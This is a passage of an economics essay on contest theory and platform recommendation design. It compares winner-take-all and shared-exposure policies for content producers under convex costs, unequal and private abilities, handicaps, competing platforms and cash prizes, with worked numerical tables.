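The same result follows more quickly from treating any policy with p_n = 0 as a blend of "top-k" policies, in which the best k items share the exposure equally. The best policy blends only the top-k policies for which the average of d_1 to d_k is highest. The sequence d falls and then rises, so its running average does too, and the average peaks at k = 1 (winner-take-all) or k = n-1 (all-but-last). The best policy for a mixed goal is therefore to use winner-take-all for some fraction of viewers and all-but-last for the others.

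Under the theorem, the platform has only one number to choose, p1, which lies between 1/(n-1) and 1. Each of the n-2 middle ranks then gets (1-p1)/(n-2). Here are some choices of p1 for five producers, with β = 2 and a weight of 0.3 on quality shown.

| p1 | Each of ranks 2 to 4 | Average quality | Quality shown | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 (all-but-last) | 0.250 | 0.437 | 0.468 | 0.446 |
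| 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.425 | 0.506 | 0.449 |
| 0.75 | 0.083 | 0.398 | 0.588 | 0.455 |
| 0.90 | 0.033 | 0.370 | 0.658 | 0.457 |
| 1 (winner-take-all) | 0 | 0.333 | 0.714 | 0.448 |

The best p1 is about 0.88, which means using winner-take-all for five viewers out of six and all-but-last for the sixth. This mix scores only about 2% more than winner-take-all alone. Mixing can add little more than that in this example, because its gain over the better of the two policies is largest when they score the same, which happens at a weight of almost exactly 0.3.

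Mixing the two extreme policies helps more in a bigger market. With 101 producers, the two extremes score equally when quality shown has a weight of about 0.12. At that weight, using winner-take-all for seven out of eight viewers scores about 14% more than either extreme.

The score can have more than one peak. With five producers and a weight of 0.25, raising p1 slightly from its all-but-last value lowers the score, but raising it to about two-thirds gives a higher score than all-but-last. A platform that adjusts p1 in small steps might therefore stop at all-but-last. Golrezaei and colleagues avoid this with a branch-and-bound search. For any range of p1, they calculate a ceiling that no policy in the range can exceed. They then keep halving the range with the highest ceiling and discard any range whose ceiling is no better than the best score so far. They prove that, if β is fixed, the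 running time grows only polynomially with the number of producers and the precision required. In practice, trying a thousand values of p1 would probably be enough.

The same shape of policy is optimal for many other goals. Golrezaei and colleagues extend the theorem to any goal that is a sum of powers of quality with positive coefficients. The theorem also covers total welfare, which counts producers' profits as well as viewers' benefit. Including profits doesn't change which policy is best, because they average zero under every policy with pn = 0.

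### When only the best item matters

Some platforms might want the best possible top item, whether or not every viewer gets it. A music service may care most about producing the occasional hit, for example, and the sponsor of a research contest needs only one good design. An item at quantile x is the best of n with probability x^(n-1), so the expected quality of the best item is

n ∫ x^(n-1) h(x)^(1/β) dx.

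Golrezaei and colleagues show that the optimal policy for this goal has the shape given above. (The gradient in their appendix has the exponent 1/β. The exponent should be 1/β - 1, with a factor of 1/β in front, but their conclusion still holds.) More specifically, we can show that the optimal policy is winner-take-all.

Take β of at least 1. The function h is linear in the policy p, and raising it to a power of 1 or less gives something concave, so the whole integral is concave in p. A concave function has no false peaks. If no small change to a policy raises the function, that policy is the best one overall. Now start from winner-take-all, where h(x) = x^(n-1), and give rank i a little more exposure. The expected best item improves at the rate

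(n/β) ∫ x^((n-1)/β) a_i(x) dx.

Each a_i has the same total, 1/n, but for worse ranks its weight is concentrated at lower quantiles, where x^((n-1)/β) is smaller. The rate is therefore highest for rank 1, and taking exposure away from the winner can only lower the quality of the best item. When β is below 1, moving exposure up the ranking improves the best item from any starting point.

In the base example, the best of the five videos has an average quality of 0.714 under winner-take-all and 0.498 under all-but-last, although all-but-last makes the typical video better.

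Zhu and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a different class of cost functions, those where c″(q), the rate at which marginal cost rises, never exceeds the square of the marginal cost c′(q). Linear and concave costs meet this condition, as do some convex ones, such as (q+1)² - 1. The cost function q² fails it for every quality below about 0.71, so their theorem doesn't cover the base example, which needs the argument from concavity.

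Zhu and colleagues also consider goals between the average and the best item. They measure a set of items by its L^p norm, the p-th root of the sum of each quality raised to the power p. (This p is a number, unrelated to the exposure policy.) At p = 1 the norm is total quality, and as p grows it approaches the quality of the best item. They show that, under the same kind of condition on costs, all-but-last is optimal for small enough p and winner-take-all for large enough p.

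With the cost function q^β, a similar calculation shows exactly where the best policy changes. Suppose the platform values an item of quality q at q^s and wants the highest average value. The average is ∫ h(x)^(s/β) dx, so winner-take-all is best when s is above β, meaning that the platform's valuation rises faster with quality than the production cost does. All-but-last is best when s is below β. When s = β, the valuation equals the production cost, and every policy with pn = 0 gives the same average value.

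### Other convex costs and other ways of sharing

The result that sharing raises the average doesn't depend on the cost function being a power of q. Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), in *Turning Up the Heat*, show that with any convex cost, contestants put in less effort when prizes become more unequal. An early draft of *Choosing Your Own Luck*, by Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023), restates this result and also states that with concave costs, more unequal prizes raise effort. They explain that bigger top prizes make contestants "swing for the fences". With convex costs, very high effort is disproportionately costly, and since each contestant's cost must still average 1/n, average effort has to fall.

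Fang and colleagues also find that effort falls when a contest gets larger. Suppose a platform has two feeds, each with five producers and one slot, and uses winner-take-all in both. At β = 2, average quality is 0.333. If the platform merges the feeds into one contest, where the best two of ten producers each win a slot, the average prize value per producer stays the same, but average quality falls to 0.298 because each producer faces more rivals for each prize and a low-effort video has even less chance of winning. Fang and colleagues use this to argue for holding promotion contests within divisions of a firm. A platform could similarly rank videos within small groups, though that helps only if average quality is the goal.

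All-but-last requires the platform to identify the worst item, which is an unusual task for a ranking system, so a rule that rewards a fixed fraction of producers may be more practical. Golrezaei and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Amy Greenwald and co-authors showing that, with convex costs, splitting the prizes equally among the top quarter of contestants achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible average quality. Contestants in that model have private information about their own ability, but the idea carries over to producers of equal ability. In a large market, the top quarter each get an exposure of about 4/n and spend that much, while everyone else spends almost nothing. Average quality is then 4^(1/β - 1) times what all-but-last achieves, which is half at β = 2 and never less than a quarter, however steep the costs.

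Rewarding the top quarter is also better for viewers than all-but-last. With β = 2 and many producers, it shows them content of about twice the quality. But it is still a poor compromise, because with 101 producers viewers get a quality of about 0.2, compared with 0.67 under winner-take-all.

### When producers can choose their luck

These results all assume that what a producer spends determines the quality of the content, but real creative work also involves choosing how much risk to take. In 1829, the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held a contest at Rainhill to choose a locomotive. Kim and colleagues use it as an example of contestants who took different amounts of risk. *Cycloped* was powered by a horse and was fairly predictable, while *Novelty* was a new type of engine that could have been superb or a complete failure. The winner, *Rocket*, was a steam locomotive with several recent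 innovations. A video maker faces a similar choice between a reliable format and an experimental one that takes about as much work.

Kim and colleagues add this choice to the all-pay contest. Each player picks an effort level and bears its cost, then can add any random noise to the result at no cost, as long as the noise averages zero and the final output isn't negative. The platform, or whoever runs the contest, ranks players by final output.

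With convex costs, players no longer have any reason to randomise their effort. Varying effort is expensive, and noise spreads out the final output for free. All players therefore choose the same effort, e, and gamble from there. In equilibrium, exposure has to rise in proportion to output, because otherwise some other fair gamble would pay off. An extra unit of effort then earns an extra 1/(n·e) in exposure. Setting this equal to the marginal cost gives

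e · c′(e) = 1/n,

which doesn't contain the policy. Kim and colleagues conclude that with strictly convex costs, average output is the same under every policy with pn = 0. Winner-take-all still counts as a maximiser, but only because it ties with all the others.

In the base example, e is 0.316. An item's final quality at quantile x is n·e·h(x), which lets us compare the two games.

| | Winner-take-all | All-but-last |
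| --- | --- | --- |
| Average quality, no gambling | 0.333 | 0.437 |
| Average quality, chosen risk | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| Quality shown, no gambling | 0.714 | 0.468 |
| Quality shown, chosen risk | 0.878 | 0.351 |

Once producers can gamble, all-but-last loses its only advantage, which was higher average quality. It had that advantage because winner-take-all made producers vary their spending, which is wasteful when costs are convex. Luck can now provide the same variety without that waste. Winner-take-all also becomes better for viewers, because the platform shows the gamble that succeeded. Producers benefit too. Each spends only 0.1 and gets an average exposure of 0.2, so together they keep half the value of the slot instead of spending all of it on competition.

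In their 2023 draft, Kim and colleagues claimed that winner-take-all maximises average effort whatever the shape of the costs. Their 2025 version limits this claim to cost functions with at most one inflexion point, meaning that the curve switches between concave and convex no more than once. Because players can add noise for free, they can produce any spread of outputs in the cheapest way. The effective cost of output is therefore always concave or linear, and with concave costs more unequal prizes raise effort. The proof is harder when costs are neither convex nor concave throughout, because the effective cost then changes with the prizes. Kim and colleagues also show that winner-take-all gives the highest expected top output in these cases, except when the cost function starts concave and becomes convex, where they find only that it is often the best.

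Whitmeyer (2026), in *Distributional Competition*, goes further and lets players choose any distribution of output, at a cost that depends on the whole distribution. For a broad class of such costs, more unequal prizes make output higher on average and riskier. The baseline game with convex costs is a special case of the same framework, but it must fall outside this class because more unequal prizes lower its average output. The papers' results differ because they make different assumptions about how producers create variety and whether doing so is costly.

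Content production probably falls somewhere between the two games. A producer can choose a riskier idea for the same weekend's work. But the model also lets the producer turn a mediocre video into a one-in-ten chance of something ten times as good, with no loss on average, and few creators can do that on demand. The average-quality advantage of all-but-last in the base example, 0.437 against 0.333, should therefore be treated as an upper limit, since the advantage shrinks as gambling becomes easier. Winner-take-all leads on quality shown in both games, so the case for it as the way to give viewers the best item doesn't depend on how easily producers can gamble.

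## What changes when some producers are better than others?

Winner-take-all gave viewers the best content when all five producers were equal, because they pushed each other hard. If one producer is clearly better, the others may stop trying, and then the better one has less reason to try too.

### One producer becomes twice as efficient

Suppose two producers, A and B, compete for one slot worth 1 under a winner-take-all policy, and each unit of quality costs either producer 2. Neither would spend more than 1 to win the slot, so neither makes an item of quality above 0.5. If F(q) is the probability that the rival's quality is below q, the equal-profit condition is F(q) - 2q = 0, so each producer chooses its quality uniformly at random between 0 and 0.5. The better of the two items has an expected quality of 1/3.

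Suppose A can make the same content for half the money, so each unit of quality costs A only 1. B still won't make a video of quality above 0.5. A could make one of quality 0.5, win for certain and keep 0.5, so A must earn at least that much in equilibrium. The highest quality the producers choose must also be 0.5. If it were lower, each could make a profit by going just above it. But they can't both make a profit, because whoever makes the lowest quality always loses.

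Let G_A(q) and G_B(q) be the probabilities that A and B make an item of quality q or lower. B must earn zero at every quality it plays, and A must earn 0.5:

G_A(q) - 2q = 0, which gives G_A(q) = 2q,

G_B(q) - q = 0.5, which gives G_B(q) = 0.5 + q.

At q = 0 the second formula gives 0.5, so B makes nothing half the time. A's strategy is the same as before the improvement, so A makes the same videos at lower cost. The strategy doesn't change because A's randomising has to keep B indifferent, which depends on B's costs and not A's.

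Both items are below q with probability 2q(0.5 + q) = q + 2q². The expected best item is therefore

∫ (1 - q - 2q²) dq from 0 to 0.5 = 1/2 - 1/8 - 1/12 = 7/24,

or about 0.29. One producer got better at making videos, nobody got worse, and viewers now see worse videos. This is the discouragement effect. Total spending also halves, from 1 to 0.5, and A keeps the difference as profit.

A larger improvement by A lowers the quality shown further. If each unit costs A an amount a, between 0 and 2, the quality shown is 1/4 + a/24. Even if A could make perfect videos at no cost, the quality shown would be only 1/4, because A needs to beat only B. But if B makes the same improvement as A, the quality shown rises to 2/3.

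The effect doesn't depend on linear costs. With costs of 4q² for both producers, the quality shown is 0.4. If A's cost falls to q², so that A gets twice the quality for the same spending, B sits out three-quarters of the time and the quality shown falls to 0.35.

Baye and colleagues point out that a difference in ability works like a difference in how much producers value the prize. A producer who pays 1 per unit of quality for a slot worth 1 behaves like one who pays 2 per unit for a slot worth 2. The same analysis therefore covers producers who earn more per view, perhaps because they have better sponsors.

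### More than two producers

Siegel's 2009 model gives the general theory. It lets players differ in almost any way, as long as they all know the differences. A player's reach is the highest quality it could make without losing money if it were sure of a prize. With m equal prizes, the threshold is the reach of the player ranked m+1 by reach. Each player's expected profit is what it would earn by winning a prize with an item exactly at the threshold, or zero if that is negative. The theorem needs a condition that rules out exact ties at the threshold. In the example, the threshold is B's reach of 0.5, so A's expected profit is 1 - 0.5 = 0.5.

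We can therefore calculate profits without solving for anyone's strategy, and total spending is the value of the prizes minus the profits. Siegel also showed that if better players have lower costs at every quality level, at most m+1 players compete for m prizes, which means only the top two compete when the winner takes all.

Under the all-but-last prize policy, every producer competes again. Suppose a star producer with a cost of 1 per unit faces four rivals with slightly different costs, all very close to 2.

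| | Winner-take-all | All-but-last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Producers who take part | 2 | 5 |
| Star's profit | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Total spending | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Average quality | 0.075 | 0.087 to 0.1 |
| Highest quality anyone makes | 0.5 | 0.125 |

With equal producers, total spending was the same under both policies, and so was average quality when costs were linear. When some producers are better than others, both differ between the policies, and sharing exposure raises average quality even with linear costs. But sharing also hurts viewers more than it did with equal producers, and they get at most 0.125 under all-but-last, compared with about 0.29 under winner-take-all.

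If the star's rivals are equal, winner-take-all has a range of equilibria, which differ in how many rivals compete. Baye and colleagues proved that total effort is highest when only one rival competes. Suppose A faces two rivals, each with a cost of 2. If both compete in the same way, the quality shown is 0.272, compared with 0.292 when A faces only one.

The result that only two producers compete depends on their cost curves not crossing. In Siegel's example, a third firm has lower costs than its rivals at low scores but higher costs at high scores. When its advantage at low scores is large enough, all three firms must compete, although the third still makes no profit on average. A channel that can make decent clips from an old archive but can't make a documentary is in a similar position.

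### Handicaps and head starts

A platform that knows A is twice as efficient can correct for this by counting A's quality at half when it ranks the two items. To reach a score of s, A must then make an item of quality 2s, which costs 2s, the same as B spends to reach s. The contest is even again, and each producer picks a score at random, spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. A's items now range up to a quality of 1. The winning score averages 1/3. A wins half the time, with an average quality of 2/3, and B wins the other half, with an average of 1/3, so the item shown has an average quality of 0.5.

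Another correction is a head start, a fixed amount that the platform adds to B's score. With a head start of 0.5 (strictly, just under 0.5), A must make a video of quality at least 0.5 to beat B, even if B makes nothing. B still sits out half the time, but A now draws its quality evenly between 0.5 and 1.

| | A's average quality | B's average quality | Quality shown | A's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
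| Both have a cost of 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0 |
| A has a cost of 1, no correction | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.292 | 0.5 |
| A's quality counts at half | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0 |
| B gets a head start of 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.125 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Both have a cost of 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0 |

The head start benefits viewers as much as making B twice as efficient would, mostly because it sets a high minimum quality for A. If the platform knew A's costs exactly, it could demand even more by promising A the slot only for a quality of nearly 1, which A would be just willing to accept.

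Both corrections need accurate information. If the platform counts A's quality at three-quarters, the quality shown is 0.370. If it handicaps A too heavily and counts A's quality at a quarter, B becomes the favourite, A often sits out, and the quality shown falls to 0.271, which is lower than with no correction.

Like all-but-last, both corrections work only if the platform can commit to them. Under either one, the platform shows the worse of the two videos a quarter of the time, and if producers don't believe it will do so, the quality shown goes back to 0.292.

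One objection to the handicap is that it is unfair, because A makes better videos but loses half the contests, and viewers who trust the ranking sometimes get the inferior item. B wins twice as often but spends twice as much, so its profit stays at zero and the benefit goes to the viewers. I think the strongest version of the objection is that the handicap removes the incentive to improve before the contest. Cutting its cost from 2 to 1 earns A a profit of 0.5 without a handicap, but nothing with one that adjusts to A's ability. A producer who foresees this has no reason to learn the craft or buy better equipment, and has some reason to look less able than it is. The one-round model leaves this out because it takes ability as given.

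The objection is much weaker when the advantage isn't skill. *Head Starts in Contests* (Siegel, 2011) studies players who differ only in their head starts, such as those an incumbent politician or a long-serving employee might have. Players with larger head starts win more often but spend less, whereas players who value the prize more win more often and also spend more.

Suppose two equal producers, A and B, again have costs of 2, but the ranking system adds 0.1 to A's score because A has been on the platform longer. A now invests nothing a fifth of the time and averages a quality of 0.16, against B's 0.24, yet A still wins 52% of the time. The average quality shown falls from 0.333 to 0.283. If the head start is 0.5 or more, B can't profitably catch up, so neither producer invests anything. Removing such a head start helps viewers, and it is hard to call the change unfair to A.

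### When only the producer knows its ability

The models so far assume that everyone knows who is better and by how much. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, objects that a challenger may suspect the incumbent is stronger but can hardly know by how much. He gives two contestants private information about their own strength and finds that the discouragement effect can reverse.

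In the two-producer example, let a producer's ability be the quality it can make for a cost of 1. If each ability is private and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, each producer makes an average quality of 0.083, and the quality shown is 0.125 on average. Now let A's ability range from 0 to 1. Kirkegaard's formulas give A an average quality of 0.133 and leave B's at 0.083, and the quality shown rises to 0.167. B's average stays the same because B works harder at some abilities and less at others. If its ability is in the top quarter of its range, where it used to win fairly comfortably, B works harder because A might now be very good. Otherwise it works less.

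When producers know each other's abilities, A's improvement never makes B try harder. Kirkegaard proved that when abilities are private, a small improvement in one of two equal contestants makes both spend more on average. This holds even if abilities cluster tightly near the top of their range, as long as any ability down to zero remains possible. In both cases, B's effort shrinks towards zero as A's advantage grows without limit. If rivals can already judge each other well from past videos, a big star will probably still discourage them.

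The advice on handicaps also changes. Kirkegaard reports two results from his related work that can't occur when abilities are known. A contest organiser may gain by handicapping the weaker contestant, and preferential treatment may hurt some of the people it is meant to help. A platform therefore can't be sure from theory alone that boosting new or small channels will raise quality.

### One prize or several?

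In 1902, Francis Galton asked how to divide £100 between first and second prizes in a competition, and suggested a ratio of about three to one. Moldovanu and Sela (2000), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, point out that Galton never said what the organiser was trying to achieve. In their model the organiser wants the highest total effort, which for a platform means the highest average quality.

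Each contestant has a private ability number c, drawn from the same known distribution. An effort of x costs c times γ(x), where the function γ is the same for everyone, so a lower c means higher ability. As in Amann and Leininger's game with private information, nobody needs to randomise. More able contestants put in more effort, so ranking contestants by effort also ranks them by ability.

Raising the first prize makes all contestants try harder, especially the most able. Raising the second prize encourages contestants of middling and low ability, but the most able try less hard because coming second is less of a loss. Moldovanu and Sela proved that the lost effort outweighs the gain whenever costs are linear or concave, whatever the distribution of abilities, so the whole prize should go to the winner. With convex costs, several prizes may be better, because a little more effort adds less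 to the costs of contestants who are doing little.

When producers are equally able and costs are linear, every policy that gives the last rank nothing produces the same average quality. This is no longer true when producers differ in ability and each knows only their own. In Moldovanu and Sela's example, three contestants have linear costs and values of c spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Average quality is 0.455 under winner-take-all and 0.386 if the top two share the prize equally.

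When producers differ in ability, the more able ones make a profit, whereas competition leaves equally able producers with none. Ability is private, and a more able producer can always copy a less able one at lower cost, so it must earn at least the profit that copying would bring. Giving more exposure to lower ranks therefore raises the profits of the producers above them and reduces what those producers spend on quality. Convex costs still favour spreading effort evenly, so the best policy balances the two effects.

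In the same example with quadratic costs, cx², Moldovanu and Sela calculate that the best split between two prizes is about 0.63 and 0.37. Calculating the qualities from their formulas shows that this split achieves little.

| | Winner-take-all | Split of 0.63 and 0.37 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average quality | 0.573 | 0.596 |
| Expected quality of the best item | 0.885 | 0.778 |
| Quality shown | 0.885 | 0.72 |

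The split raises average quality by 4% and lowers the quality shown by almost a fifth.

Zhang found the exact condition under which winner-take-all maximises total effort. For example, if costs are quadratic and ability, measured as the value a contestant puts on the prize, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, winner-take-all is best for up to four contestants. With five or more, it is better to share the prize at least some of the time. If costs are convex and the first bit of effort costs almost nothing, sharing is always better once the contest is large enough. *Effort-Maximizing Contests* finds that, with such costs, nearly every contestant in a very large contest should get a prize.

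These results are consistent because the best prizes depend on how much abilities vary. When all producers are equal and costs are convex, all-but-last gives the highest average quality, as Golrezaei and colleagues found. When the best producer is at most twice as able as the worst, three producers should get unequal prizes. When ability can be anything down to zero, three producers with the same quadratic cost should compete for a single prize. A platform open to anybody with a phone is probably closer to the last case, so private ability weakens the argument for all-but-last even if the platform cares only about average quality. The argument is strong again when the catalogue is very large.

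### When content only has to be good enough

A platform may want as many videos as possible to have clear sound and accurate facts, but care little about improvements beyond that. *Contest Design with Threshold Objectives* (Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg, 2021) studies such goals when costs are linear and abilities are private. It gives the example of a health insurer that would rather get many subscribers to exercise a bit than a few to exercise for hours.

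If the organiser wants as many contestants as possible to reach a fixed level, the best rank-based policy divides the prize equally among the top k, where k depends on the level and on the distribution of abilities. The proof again treats each policy as a blend of such equal splits. Each split has a cut-off, the lowest ability at which a contestant reaches the required level. Blending two splits can't push the cut-off below the lower of the two, so the organiser should use the split with the lower cut-off.

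With three producers whose abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas give the following shares of producers who reach the required quality.

| Required quality | Winner-take-all | Top two share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 58% | 64% |
| 0.10 | 47% | 43% |
| 0.15 | 39% | 20% |

Sharing exposure therefore helps with a low standard and backfires with a high one.

Elkind and colleagues also consider an organiser who values improvements only between a lower and an upper level. The best rank-based policy then blends at most three equal splits, so it has up to three sizes of prize. Blending may not improve much on a single split. They prove that the best single split achieves at least half of what the best policy does, and in their three-player example the blend beats it by only about 1%.

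Prizes based on rank are poorly suited to getting producers to meet a fixed standard. If the organiser can observe quality and base prizes on it, it can maximise the number of producers who meet the standard by dividing the prize equally, and only among those who do. An exposure policy based only on ranks can't do this, because it always shows someone's video, even if every video is bad.

### Platforms that compete for producers

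A talented producer can also leave for another platform. If sharing exposure attracted more talented producers, a platform might have to share it to keep up with its competitors, even if it would prefer winner-take-all.

*Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) models several organisers who each divide a fixed budget into prizes by rank. Contestants with private skill and linear costs see all the prizes, enter one contest each and choose how much effort to make. Winner-take-all is a dominant strategy for each organiser, meaning that it is at least as good as any other division of the budget whatever the other organisers do. This holds for any goal that adds up contestants' efforts and gives a better rank at least as much weight as a worse one, including total effort and the winner's effort. With a single platform and linear costs, winner-take-all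 therefore also maximises the quality shown, because it produces the best top item and always shows it.

The reason is that the prize policy affects which producers enter. Deng and colleagues prove that each contestant enters the contest with the highest expected prize for someone of their skill. Suppose five producers choose between two platforms with equal audiences, one using winner-take-all and the other splitting exposure equally between its top two. A producer at the very top of the skill range expects a prize of 1 on the first platform and 0.5 on the second. The expected prize on the first platform is lower for less skilled producers because they are more likely to meet someone better. It falls to 0.5 at about the 84th percentile of skill, so everyone above that level chooses winner-take-all.

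If an organiser instead wants to attract as many contestants as possible above some skill level, regardless of how hard they work, the best response is always to split the prize equally among the top k. A new platform that needs a catalogue quickly might have this goal.

The winner-take-all result depends on linear costs, and Deng and colleagues leave other cost functions to future work. With convex costs, sharing the prize can raise total effort even for an organiser with no competitors, so there is no reason to expect winner-take-all to remain dominant for raising total effort. The model also allows each contestant to enter only one contest, whereas a producer can often upload the same video to several platforms with almost no extra effort.

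## Should a platform reward quality with exposure or with money?

An exposure prize costs the platform no money, but the platform can reward the third-place producer only by showing someone the third-best video. In the base example, with five producers and β = 2, the best video has an average quality of 0.498 under all-but-last, but the video shown averages only 0.468 because the platform picks at random among the top four. With cash, the platform could reward the third-place producer and still show everyone the best video.

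### Cash for the runners-up

Suppose the platform always shows the best of the five videos and pays each of the four best producers 0.25 in cash, so the prizes still total 1. Producers face the same reward for each rank as under all-but-last exposure, so they play the same equilibrium. Average quality stays at 0.437, but the quality shown rises from 0.468 to 0.498.

This calculation assumes that the top slot brings its holder only the cash, but on a real platform it usually also brings sponsors, followers or fame. Suppose the slot itself is worth a third of the total reward, and the platform shares the other two-thirds equally in cash among the four best. The winner then gets 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, and the next three get 1/6 each. The table compares cash with an exposure policy that gives each rank the same total reward.

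| Share of the reward that comes with the slot | Average quality | Quality shown, exposure only | Quality shown, cash for the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.437 | 0.468 | 0.498 |
| One-third | 0.425 | 0.506 | 0.586 |
| Two-thirds | 0.398 | 0.588 | 0.657 |
| All (winner-take-all) | 0.333 | 0.714 | 0.714 |

Cash never beats winner-take-all on quality shown. When viewers always see the best item, quality shown equals the expected quality of the best item, which winner-take-all also maximises. Cash helps a platform that also cares about average quality, since it can support the runners-up with a smaller drop in the quality viewers see. With a weight of 0.3 on quality shown, the cash scheme in the third row scores about 4% more than the best exposure policy.

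If the slot's own value is a problem, the platform can offset it by paying the winner less cash than the runners-up, as long as the slot is worth no more than 0.25. Above that, the winner would have to pay the platform.

To offer cash prizes, the platform also needs to control the money. On YouTube's long videos, producers get 55% of the net advertising revenue, according to *After One-Click Video* (2026). YouTube could divide that money by rank instead of by views, but it can't divide what sponsors pay producers directly. Cash prizes are still easier to commit to than all-but-last exposure, because a payment can be written into a contract.

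### When viewers can keep scrolling

The one-slot game assumes that exposure is scarce, so a video can gain a view only if another loses one. Yi Chen, Fei Li and Marcel Preuss drop that assumption in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*. Viewers in their model can watch as much as they like, but each item or advertisement takes attention.

Each producer has an ability θ and works in one category, such as cooking or football. Effort e reduces the producer's payoff by e and produces quality q = θe. A producer who reaches an audience of size X gets a benefit u(X), for example from sponsors or the pleasure of being noticed. A viewer gets vq from an item in their favourite category, where v is how much they care about quality, and nothing from other categories or from advertisements. Each item and each advertisement reduces the viewer's payoff by c. The platform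 earns money only from advertisements.

Suppose first that the platform knows everyone's ability and tastes. It adds advertisements until each viewer is only just willing to stay, so its revenue is proportional to the net benefit that viewers get from the content. It also demands as much effort from each producer as the audience is worth to them, e = u(X). The value to the platform of showing an item to one more viewer is then proportional to

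(vq - c) + θ u′(X) V,

where V is the sum of v over all the interested viewers who already watch the item. The first part is what the extra viewer gains or loses by watching, which is simply -c if the item is from the wrong category. The second part is the network term. A larger audience raises the producer's effort by u′(X) and quality by θ times that, and everyone who was already watching benefits.

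The platform should show the item whenever the sum is positive, even if the viewer would have been better off not watching. Chen, Li and Preuss call these recommendations attention subsidies. Their formulas can be applied to a hypothetical platform with four categories and a million interested viewers in each, where v is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, c = 0.2, and u(X) = √X, with X in millions.

| Ability | Audience (millions) | Quality | Who loses by watching |
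| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.19 | 0 | 0 | Nobody |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | Half of the interested viewers |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | Nobody |
| 0.6 | 2.25 | 0.9 | 1.25 million from other categories |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.6 | 3 million from other categories |

Chen and colleagues call the jump from no audience to a million viewers the attention cliff. It exists because a small audience gives a producer too little incentive to make something worth watching. If the platform showed the producer with ability 0.2 only to the keenest tenth of the category, the producer would make an item of quality 0.06. Those viewers would value it at about 0.09, less than half of what they give up by watching. With the whole category watching, the producer puts in three times as much effort, and the item is just good enough to be worth showing.

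At ability 0.6, the platform has run out of interested viewers and starts showing the item to people who don't care about the category. Each of them loses 0.2, for a total loss of 0.25 million. But the extra audience raises quality from 0.6 to 0.9, a total gain of 0.3 million for the million viewers who do care. Football fans who are shown cooking videos also get something in return, because showing football videos to cooking fans makes the football videos better.

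This is the same conflict as in the one-slot game, except that all-but-last harms viewers by showing them weaker videos, while this platform mostly harms them by showing them excellent videos on the wrong subject.

### Rewarding a quality level instead of a rank

On a real platform, the algorithm can measure how well a video does but can't separate talent from hard work. An able producer could match a less able one's video with little effort, so the platform has to leave able producers a profit to get better videos from them. In the made-up example, if abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and only the producers know them, the lowest ability that gets an audience rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The ability at which the platform brings in other categories rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and the ability that earns everyone's attention rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

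The platform can achieve this by publishing how many viewers an item of each quality will get. An item below 0.6 gets no viewers, an item of quality 0.6 gets the million viewers in its category, an item of quality 1 gets about 2.3 million, and an item of quality 1.4 or higher gets all four million. Producers with abilities between 0.6 and 0.7 all make items of quality 0.6, and the more able ones do so with less effort. Producers with abilities above 0.9 all make items of quality 1.4, because the platform has no more viewers to offer for higher quality.

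The platform also doesn't know how much each viewer cares about quality. Chen and colleagues show that it can handle this by giving all viewers who prefer the same category one ordered feed, much like infinite scroll, and letting each viewer decide when to stop. The feed mixes in advertisements and off-topic items because viewers would otherwise watch the good part and leave. The on-topic quality a viewer gets per unit of attention never rises as the viewer scrolls, so viewers who care more about quality scroll at least as far as the others.

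Keen viewers keep some of their benefit in this case, so the platform can't turn all of it into advertising revenue. The platform therefore undervalues good content and excludes some producers whom viewers would want. Niche categories are hurt most and can disappear. An ad-free platform that cared only about viewers would still use attention subsidies, but it would also admit less able producers.

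A rank contest works differently in several ways:

- A producer facing a schedule doesn't need to guess what rivals will do, so there is no reason to randomise. Each one picks the quality that suits their ability.
- A strong producer doesn't slack off because the rivals are weak, since the target doesn't depend on them.
- A schedule requires more knowledge. The platform has to measure quality on an absolute scale and know roughly how ability is distributed and what an audience is worth to a producer. A ranking only needs the order.

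The last point is the schedule's main weakness. If the platform sets the minimum too high, nobody meets it and viewers get nothing, while a rank contest among the same producers would still give them something.

### When money takes over from exposure

Chen and colleagues then let the platform pay producers directly. In their model, π(X) is the money value of an audience X to its producer, and z is what the platform earns from one unit of attention spent on advertisements. The producer's total reward is π(X) plus any cash payment.

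Showing an item to one more uninterested viewer uses up attention that the platform could have sold for z, and the producer gains π′(X) from that viewer. Exposure is therefore the cheaper way to deliver a given reward when π′(X) is above z, and money is cheaper when it is below. If each extra viewer is worth less to a producer than the one before, there is a single ability cut-off. Producers below it get only exposure, while those above it get a fixed amount of exposure and any further reward in money. If π is more irregular, for instance because sponsors only take an interest above a certain audience size, the platform may switch back and forth between the two.

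Suppose π(X) = 2√X, so that an extra viewer is worth 1/√X to a producer with an audience of X million. If z = 0.6, the platform expands an able producer's audience to about 2.8 million before it starts to pay cash. If z = 0.8, it stops at about 1.6 million. More profitable advertising raises z, so it leads to more cash and fewer irrelevant recommendations. Chen and colleagues point out that restrictions on targeted advertising could have the opposite effect, because the platform would lose less revenue by giving attention to producers instead of selling it. However, the model has only one platform, so irritated viewers have no rival to switch to.

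This advice and the cash calculation for the one-slot game reach opposite results, but both follow from comparing what a view is worth to the producer with what the platform gives up to provide it. In the one-slot game, the best producer got the exposure and the runners-up got cash, while here the less able producers get exposure and the stars get cash. With one slot, showing the runner-up displaces a better video. In a feed that viewers can keep scrolling, showing a decent cooking video to a cooking fan displaces only an advertisement, and the platform gives up the most when it shows a star's video to people with no interest in the subject.

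### Recommending a worse match on purpose

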